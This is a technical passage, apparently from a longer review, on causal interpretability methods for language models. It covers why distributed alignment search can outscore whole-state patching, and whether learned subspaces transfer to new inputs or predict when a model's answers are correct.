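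The method needs natural examples of every combination of values that a swap might produce, and the researcher's algorithm determines which examples count as matching. The researchers also warn that bringing states closer to natural ones reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. The added loss also doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. In the three-unit network, with a base of 1 and a source of 5, it would penalize the correct swap, which replaces c, because a stays at 1. The loss would be lower for a swap along the diagonal between a and c, which produces the natural state (5, 0, 5) but includes a, a unit that has no effect on the output.

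## Learned swaps that change the output more than swapping the whole state

In published results, swapping along a single learned direction often changes a network's output more than copying the entire activation vector from the source run, even though the swap copies only part of that vector. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for whether a movie review is positive or negative. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping along this direction shifted the log-odds of the answer by 109.8 percent of the difference between a positive and a negative review, while copying the whole state at the same places gives exactly 100 percent. On CausalGym, the benchmark of grammatical minimal pairs, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

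Researchers usually take a larger effect as evidence that a direction isolates a variable more cleanly. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz ask whether the excess over swapping the whole state comes from the network or from how the direction was trained.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state. Let w be the gradient of the log-odds, which lists how strongly they respond to a small change in each activation. To first order, meaning that we treat this response as a straight line, copying the whole state changes the log-odds by w·Δ. A swap along a direction d of length one adds (d·Δ)d to the base state, so its effect is

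effect(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

For a full set of orthogonal directions, the added vectors sum to Δ, so their effects sum to w·Δ. Swapping along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state only if swaps along the other directions have a negative total effect.

Suppose the state has two numbers, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1.73). These vectors are 60 degrees apart.

| What the swap copies | Change in the state | Change in log-odds |
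|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of Δ | (0.25 + 0.75, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of w | (0.25, 0.43) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between Δ and w | (0.75, 0.43) | 1.5 |
| Direction at right angles to the halfway one | (0.25, −0.43) | −0.5 |

The second number is the same on both inputs, so copying the whole state doesn't change it. The halfway swap raises it by 0.43, and the swap in the last row lowers it by the same amount. The log-odds depend strongly on this number.

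For a single pair of inputs, the halfway direction always has the largest effect:

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

Here |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the vectors. If the angle between them is θ and the whole-state effect is positive, this maximum is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect. The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees, copying the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still changes the output, as in the swaps that activate dormant pathways.

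When one unit direction d is used for many pairs, its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ. The eigenvalues of M add up to the average whole-state effect, and the largest eigenvalue is the highest average effect any one direction can have. Researchers can calculate this maximum before training anything, and it can be lower than the whole-state effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used sentences with twenty different names, no single direction they found matched whole-state patching in any model, but DAS exceeded it with 16 dimensions.

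### What each training objective rewards

The training objective determines where a learned direction ends up within the range of effects that the network and inputs make possible. DAS normally minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the source's answer becomes more probable. Suppose the network gives that answer a probability of 70 percent on the source input. A swap that reproduces this probability has a loss of 0.36, while one that raises it to 99 percent has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favors swaps that make the answer more probable than it is on the source input. Tigges and colleagues trained their direction to increase the difference in log-odds, which has no upper limit.

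A squared error aimed at a target effect is lowest when the swap has exactly that effect. Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed another alternative, CDAS, for steering models' behaviour. They argued that training to maximize an answer's probability makes steering prone to overfitting. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, CDAS makes the same swaps as DAS but tries to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. It minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

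JS(P, Q) = ½KL(P‖A) + ½KL(Q‖A)

P is the distribution after the swap, Q is the distribution on the source input, and A is their average. KL measures how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, so in the example above, CDAS would penalize a swap that raised the probability from 70 to 99 percent.

### Results at the last state

Tanyel and Ayvaz first compared these objectives at the last state, the residual stream at the final token after the last layer. The next-token prediction depends on nothing else that differs between the two runs, so copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. They call this effect the total effect, T.

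They trained single directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks involving grammar, sentiment, facts and names. Training with cross-entropy gave a median effect between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. From the same random starting points, training with a squared error aimed at T gave effects a median of 3 percent away from T, and CDAS gave median effects between 0.91 and 1.06 times T.

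In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task, some direction had an effect significantly above T. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of these. In nearly all the exceptions, the base's answer was "ever", which the models typically gave a probability below 1 percent. Lowering that probability further can raise the log-odds a lot, but it barely reduces the cross-entropy loss.

The angle between w and Δ also predicted how large the excess could be. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was about 80 degrees. The formula's median error in predicting the maximum effect was 2 to 6 percent, depending on the model, excluding Gemma-2, which limits the size of its final scores. This is strong evidence for the geometric explanation at the last state.

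An excess could also arise if the source differed from the base in a second property that pushed the answer the other way. Whole-state patching would copy both properties, while DAS might copy only one. Some of CausalGym's sentence pairs change both the noun and its number, such as "senators" to "minister". But when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

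Overfitting does not explain the excess either. On new prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities, DAS exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it. Testing on new inputs can reveal that a direction works only on the training examples, but a boost that applies to every input will still be present in the new results.

### Results inside the network

Earlier in the network, information can reach the output by several routes, so copying the state at one site usually produces only part of T. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of those sites.

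One example changes a positive review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", to a negative one with "vile" and "hated". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, while swapping along the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T.

Much of this excess depends on attention. The last token's attention to an earlier token depends partly on the earlier token's state, and swapping along a learned direction can increase this attention where copying the whole state would not. To measure this, the researchers repeated the swaps with all later attention weights fixed at their values in the base run. This removed 58 percent of DAS's total excess across the sites, but only 10 percent of the whole-state effect. At the verb in the movie review, the effect of DAS fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T.

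DAS changed the output at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. The median DAS effect at these sites was only 0.04 T, but about a tenth of the effects were above 0.43 T. They resemble the hidden pathways described in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, although a swap along one direction never moves the state farther than copying the whole state.

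Inside the network, swaps learned with a squared error aimed at T still exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 T, compared with 0.11 T for cross-entropy, because patching the whole state produces much less than T at most sites. CDAS has a similar weakness, since its target is the source run's complete output. It produced a significant excess at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect.

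When Tanyel and Ayvaz set the target of the squared error to each site's whole-state effect, the learned effects came close to that target. This match is partly by design, and it does not prove that the learned directions represent the right variable. In the two-number example, the directions of Δ and w have the same effect even though they are 60 degrees apart. The match does show that the excess over the whole-state effect depends on the objective, because the kind of swap stayed the same.

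### The published results again

One CausalGym task tests whether a model continues a sentence beginning "No consultant" with "any" and one beginning "The consultant" with "some". For Pythia-31m, Arora and colleagues report scores of 5.16 for DAS and 2.09 for whole-state patching, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 174 and 8. Subtracting the scores for arbitrary answer words leaves DAS with 0.66, below the 1.93 for whole-state patching.

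Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's code confused the token positions of the base and source sentences, an error that affected 19 of the 29 tasks. In corrected runs on five models with up to 410 million parameters, the scores of probes and differences of means on these tasks rose to about the level of whole-state patching, so the published ranking had understated both methods. DAS still scored higher than every other method and whole-state patching on all 19 tasks.

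The benchmark's account of where information travels was better supported. For the task with "any", Arora and colleagues had concluded that Pythia-1b moves information about negation from "No" to later words, ending at the main verb. Whole-state patching showed the same path. However, in layers 6 to 8, DAS still produced effects of 1.1 to 1.4 T at "No", where whole-state patching produced at most 0.06 T. Someone who relied only on DAS might conclude that the network was still using the state at "No".

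The sentiment result is weaker evidence of an excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the experiment, the direction scored 114.7 percent, with a 95 percent range of 85 to 137 percent. The test used fewer than 30 prompts per model. The original researchers had trained the direction by swapping it only at the adjective but tested it by swapping it at every position, so they did not directly train it to produce the effect they reported.

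### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever researchers report a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Try the site alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use whichever gives the site the larger effect on the training pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
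3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention fixed. The table shows the check applied to the movie review, with effects given as multiples of T.

| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | Share of DAS effect removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
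| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3 percent |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17 percent |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89 percent |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0 percent |

The check compares measured effects, so it still works where the first-order theory is inaccurate. Inside the network, for example, DAS exceeded the theory's predicted maximum at 4,894 sites.

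But the check cannot show whether a direction is the right one. In the three-unit network with a dormant unit, swapping along the misleading diagonal has the same effect as copying the whole state, so the ratio of their effects is one. Conversely, swapping along the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted for name position in GPT-2 had a larger effect than swapping the whole state.

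A near-zero effect from swapping the whole state can also be misleading when the network stores information in several places, as in the stories about characters' beliefs. The first step allows for one additional part of the sentence, but not three or more. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested only single directions inside the network, and none of their models had been trained to follow instructions.

### What interchange intervention accuracy hides

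Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often a swap produces the source's answer, not how far it moves the log-odds. If the log-odds of the source's answer are −2 on the base input, a swap that adds 5 brings them to 3 and one that adds 15 brings them to 13, but IIA counts each as one success. Swapping the sentiment direction changed every answer on its test set, so IIA would not show whether it moved the log-odds further than swapping the whole state does.

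But if the network gets some source inputs wrong, a swap with a larger effect than copying the whole state can raise IIA. Suppose copying the whole state adds only 1.5 to the log-odds, which leaves them at −0.5 and the answer unchanged. Swapping a direction with three times the effect brings them to 2.5, which counts as a success in IIA. At the last state, DAS had a significantly higher IIA than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded T. This may be why some of the rotations that Sutter and colleagues trained scored above the network's own accuracy.

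The comparison with swapping the whole state applies when the predicted answer is the source's own answer. RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also test whether other attributes stay the same, so a learned subspace can legitimately score higher on them than the whole state, because swapping the whole state can change those attributes too.

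## Whether a learned subspace still works on new kinds of input

Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps whatever directions make the training swaps succeed. Those directions may represent the variable, or the swaps may succeed only because of something the training inputs have in common. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing the learned subspace, without further training, on inputs that differ from the training inputs in a known way.

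A test that uses too few kinds of input can miss a mistake. In the two-unit network, which outputs "true" when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, treating the neuron h₁ as x₁ fails on only one of the 16 pairs, the one with source (1, 1) and base (0, 1). A researcher who never used (1, 1) as a source would count 12 successes in 12 swaps, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent, and would get the same result however often they repeated those swaps.

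Researchers have used four kinds of test, listed here roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

| Test | What is new | What a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs | Inputs from the same template | The subspace fits individual training examples |
| New values or wording | Names, numbers or phrasing | The subspace depends on particular words or numbers |
| New task | A task or sentence type that should use the same variable | The subspace works for one task only |
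| Predicting correctness | Inputs that the network sometimes gets wrong | The subspace has no bearing on the network's own answers |

The RAVEL and MIB benchmarks both score subspaces on inputs that DAS was not trained on. This detects simple memorization, but a flexible map can pass such a test even on a network that has learned nothing.

### New names, numbers and wording

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, non-linear maps could fit a randomly initialized language model perfectly on name prediction, but not when the test names were new. With new names, a non-linear map still fit the trained version of the model perfectly, and a linear map scored reasonably high. Unlike new sentences alone, new names therefore distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not. The paper's main text describes the result more broadly, as a failure of the learned map to generalize,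 but its appendix reports this failure only for the random network.

A likely explanation is that a random network's activations still contain the names, even though the network does nothing useful with them. A flexible map can learn from a million training swaps how to handle each name separately, but this doesn't help with names that weren't in those swaps.

A map can work on new values and still match a network to the wrong algorithm. Sutter and colleagues fitted maps to networks with a known algorithm. The objects being compared were random vectors, so practically every object in the test was new, yet non-linear maps fitted a wrong algorithm perfectly in one of the networks. Success on new values is therefore good evidence against memorization, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm is the right one.

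In the best-known test of this kind for linear maps, Wu and colleagues studied how Alpaca checks whether a price falls within a range. They found that the match between Alpaca's activations and the price checks was robust to changes in the inputs and instructions. This is reassuring because the rotation had enough learned parameters to fit accidental details of a single prompt.

### Natural states and transfer

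*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines whether a subspace is less likely to work on new inputs if swapping it produces unnatural states.

The experiment used artificial states in which one dimension could be −1 or 1 and another could be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gave ten classes. The researchers split the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group. They trained a small classifier and an alignment on one group, then tested the alignment on the other.

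Alignments trained only to keep swapped states close to natural ones transferred better than alignments trained on the classifier's output. A greater distance between swapped and natural states during training was associated with lower interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the other group. In a regression with 30 data points, this distance explained 73 percent of the variation in that accuracy.

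This correlation could be useful because researchers can measure the distance before they have new inputs to test. But it does not prove that the distance caused the failures, since the two ways of training may differ in other ways. The setting was also very simple, with the same two dimensions determining the class in both groups. In a language model, new inputs may involve different dimensions.

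### From one grammatical construction to another

A harder test is to use a subspace in a task that DAS didn't train it on. Feucht and colleagues did this when they copied totals from questions about months into ordinary sums. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tried it systematically with grammar in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*.

In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" is the object of "ate" but comes before it. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" is a different construction that also has a filler and a gap. Many linguistic theories hold that such constructions share an underlying structure. If a language model also processes them in a shared way, a direction learned from some of these constructions should work in others.

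The researchers used seven constructions and built pairs of sentences that differ in whether there is a gap. Three of them are shown here, with the expected next word or punctuation mark in brackets:

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked [.] | I know that the man liked [him] |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked [.] | It was clear that the man liked [the boy] |
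| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked [was] | That the man liked [it] |

They used DAS to learn a single direction from six of the constructions and tested it on the seventh. They did this at every layer of Pythia-1.4b and at each position from the filler onwards. As in CausalGym, they measured how far a swap shifted the odds towards the source's continuation.

The researchers compared this transfer with two control tasks. One was agreement, as in "The boys that the man liked are", which relates words a similar distance apart but does not depend on a filler and gap. The other contrasted verbs such as "ran", which leads to a full stop, with verbs such as "liked", which leads to "him", in sentences without a filler. At every position in single-clause sentences, the effect was significantly larger on the left-out constructions than on either control. Two larger Pythia models gave similar results.

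The control with "ran" and "liked" was meant to rule out a direction that simply makes certain answers more likely. It does this better at the verb than at earlier positions. A swap changes the base only as much as the source and base differ along the direction. Before the verb, the control sentences differ only in details such as "last night" and "yesterday", whose values along the direction may be almost the same. The swap would then have little effect even if the direction made a full stop more likely.

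The variety of continuations is better evidence. When the researchers trained on one construction at a time, transfer into pseudo-clefts was particularly strong. The word after the gap in a pseudo-cleft is "was", so a direction that only made a full stop more likely would not produce this result.

#### Where transfer was weaker

Transfer was stronger when the fillers in the training and test sentences were both people ("who") or both things ("what"), even when the sentences used the same construction. In standard accounts, this distinction is not part of the structure of these constructions, so the direction probably represents more than the presence of a gap.

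Common constructions tended weakly to transfer well to others, and rarer ones tended to benefit more from transfer. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models learn robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for similar rare ones. But relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred to few others, and the rare construction in "Actually, the boy, the man liked" gained little. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how much these constructions differ from the rest, but they compared only seven constructions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how language models learn these constructions, describes the findings as evidence that the constructions share a representation but contribute to it unequally.

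Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked only partly in two-clause sentences. They had an effect at the first three positions, where nothing in the input yet distinguishes the two kinds of sentence. The effect dropped at the first verb and recovered gradually up to the second verb, where the gap can occur.

### Predicting which answers are right

The tests so far check whether researchers can still control a network on new inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses learned subspaces to predict whether a model's answer to a new prompt is correct. It proposes two methods, both of which start from prompts the model answers correctly.

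#### Counterfactual simulation

If a model solves a new prompt in its usual way, the value in the relevant subspace should also work when copied into other prompts. Suppose the new prompt is about Ann and Bob, and Bob gives someone a ring. The variable is whether the recipient's name came first or second.

1. Use DAS on prompts that the model answers correctly to find the subspace for this variable.
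2. Run the model on the new prompt, and store the value in the subspace and the model's answer. If the answer is "Ann", the variable should be "first".
3. Copy the stored value into the run on a correctly answered prompt, such as one that mentions Carl and then Dana. The model should now answer "Carl".
4. Repeat with other correctly answered prompts and calculate how often the model gives the expected answer. The higher the share, the more likely it is that the original answer was right.

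Using many base prompts averages out the effects of everything else in them. Another version computes the score from the probabilities of the first few words of the answer.

A researcher can derive the expected answer from the prompt or from the model's own answer. Someone who works out the variable from the prompt already knows the right answer, so there is nothing left to predict. Using the model's answer avoids this problem but can miss a mistake made before the variable was computed. If the subspace contains "second" when it should contain "first", the model may answer "Bob", and copying the value will consistently produce the second name, so the wrong answer would get a high score.

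#### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation requires several extra runs for each new prompt. Value probing is cheaper:

1. Find the subspace with DAS, as before.
2. On the correctly answered prompts, train a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the activations in the subspace.
3. Apply the classifier to the new prompt and use the probability of the most likely value as the score.

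When a variable has two values, a score near 50 percent means the activations lie between those values. Huang and colleagues expected this more often when the model was wrong. They also hoped to detect activations outside the range of the known values. A linear classifier is poorly suited to detecting these, because it generally becomes more confident as activations move further from its decision boundary, even if they are unlike anything in the training data.

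#### Results on changed prompts

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: identifying a name, checking a price against two bounds, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. They then changed each task's prompts in two ways, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy but left the task the same.

They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows one change for each task. "Confidence" is the best of four scores based on the probability the model assigned to its own answer. The probe is a linear classifier trained on right and wrong answers, using activations at the prompt's last token.

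| Change | Model's accuracy (percent) | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96 to 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 98 to 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City prompts in another language | 90 to 86 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Misleading extra option | 65 to 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 97 to 92 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

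Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Its advantage was largest where researchers had a full algorithm for the task. For the multiple-choice questions, the algorithm covered only the position of the right option, not the law or mathematics needed to choose it. On the unchanged multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor than counterfactual simulation.

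The scoring method also mattered. Checking whether the model said yes or no gave the 0.856 for another currency, while using the probabilities of the first words gave only 0.624, no better than confidence.

On the original price prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency changed, counterfactual simulation scored higher. A method can therefore predict well on familiar inputs by using information that has little to do with how the model solves the task.

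Counterfactual simulation differs from the probe in both location and method, so comparing the same kind of probe at different locations helps separate the two effects. For names, prices and cities, moving the probe from the last token to the location of the causal variable raised its average score on changed prompts from about 0.70 to 0.81. This supports the researchers' claim that causal variables are more reliable predictors. Value probing was less successful, averaging about 0.75 over the ten changes, compared with 0.72 for the simplest measure of confidence.

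In the city task, harder inputs lowered the score for confidence but not for simulation. Each prompt gave two example cities from one country, followed by a city from a different country. When the examples were from Vietnam, the model was right 89 percent of the time, and confidence and simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while simulation stayed at 0.931.

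#### High IIA without good predictions

Subspaces with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100 percent. Some subspaces in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. If so, the mistake happens later, and the subspace can be a real feature even though it is a poor predictor of correctness.

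They suggest that when two subspaces have similar IIA, researchers might prefer the one that better predicts correctness. This makes sense for detecting errors, but someone who wants to know where the model first computes a variable might have good reason to choose the other.

### The argument from prediction

Even a contrived map can give researchers control over a network. Geiger and colleagues argue that such control would be enough if the goal were only to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time. But researchers usually observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases, and perhaps after further training. Most tasks are also too open-ended for any list of examples to define them.

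In their example, a child sees two pairs of objects, shown as shapes and faces, and solves the task by checking whether each pair matches and then comparing the results. A child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the original test did not measure a general ability to compare relations, and the mental state that seemed to represent "same" would at best represent sameness among a limited range of things.

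In a neural network, this kind of prediction works only if new inputs produce the right values in the same part of the network. Two matching arrows would have to produce the same value there as two matching faces. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this. For example, the lookup table that fits an arbitrary algorithm to the two-unit network has entries for only four inputs, so it can't be used to predict the value for a fifth.

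The argument therefore gives a reason to prefer some maps over others without assuming that features must be linear. Geiger and colleagues cite the work on predicting correctness as support. They also mention a stricter view, that a claim that a network represents something is justified only if the representation is central to how the network generalizes. They find this view sensible when the aim is to predict behaviour on a wide range of new inputs.

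### When a real feature fails to transfer

A learned subspace may fail to transfer because the network uses a different mechanism on the new inputs, even if the subspace was not an artefact. For example, suppose a network outputs the number it receives by adding two hidden units. The first unit equals the number up to 10 and then stays at 10. The second is zero up to 10 and then equals the excess over 10.

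Swapping the first unit always works on numbers up to 10. With base 3 and source 14, however, the swap gives 10 instead of 14. The network does use the first unit to carry small numbers, but it would be wrong to claim that this unit carries every number.

Several controls can help identify the cause of a failure. The first is to measure the network's own accuracy on the new inputs, since a network that cannot do the new task may never compute the variable. Copying the whole state can then show whether the relevant information is still at that location. In the example, copying both units gives 14, so the failure comes from copying too little.

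Researchers can also train a new subspace on the new inputs. Doing this with numbers above 10 would show that swapping the second unit works there. Boguraev and colleagues similarly compared directions trained on two-clause sentences with those trained on single-clause sentences. If the new subspace works and the old one fails, the network may represent the variable differently on the new inputs. But a new search can also find a false match, so the new subspace needs the same tests as the original.

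### When a misleading direction transfers

A subspace can also keep working on new inputs even though the network does not normally use it. In the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues devised, swaps along the direction midway between an unused unit and a dormant one control the output for every pair of numbers, although the network never uses this route on ordinary inputs. Their misleading direction in GPT-2 also kept its effect on new names and a new template. In such cases, transfer shows that swaps along the direction reliably control the output, but not that the network itself uses that direction.

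Inputs that the network gets wrong can help show which subspace it uses. Suppose a fault in the three-unit network sets c, the unit that carries the input to the output, to zero whenever the input is 7, so the network wrongly outputs 0. Copying c from this run into a run with input 1 also gives 0. Swapping along the misleading direction instead gives 7, because the unused unit a still contains 7.

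Control tasks with the same possible answers but without the variable can detect a direction that only favours certain words, provided that the source and base differ along that direction. Repeating the entire procedure on a random network shows how much of the transfer the map can produce by itself, as it did for name prediction. Swaps between an old task and a new one test whether a value means the same thing in both, since a subspace could work within each task separately even if the meanings differed.

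### How far a feature has to transfer

There is no agreed standard for how much transfer is enough. The direction for gaps works across constructions, but its effect depends partly on whether the filler is a person and weakens in sentences with two clauses. One could call it a feature for gaps that the model applies imperfectly, or a feature for a narrower property that often accompanies gaps. Boguraev and colleagues similarly ask how consistently a system must behave to count as following a rule. They point out that the categories may be fuzzy in people too, so imperfect transfer need not be a defect of the model or the method.

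Researchers can avoid part of the problem by making narrower claims, such as "this subspace represents the position of the recipient's name in English sentences with two people". But they need to choose the range of inputs before running the test. Otherwise they could exclude the inputs that caused each failure, and almost any subspace would eventually pass.
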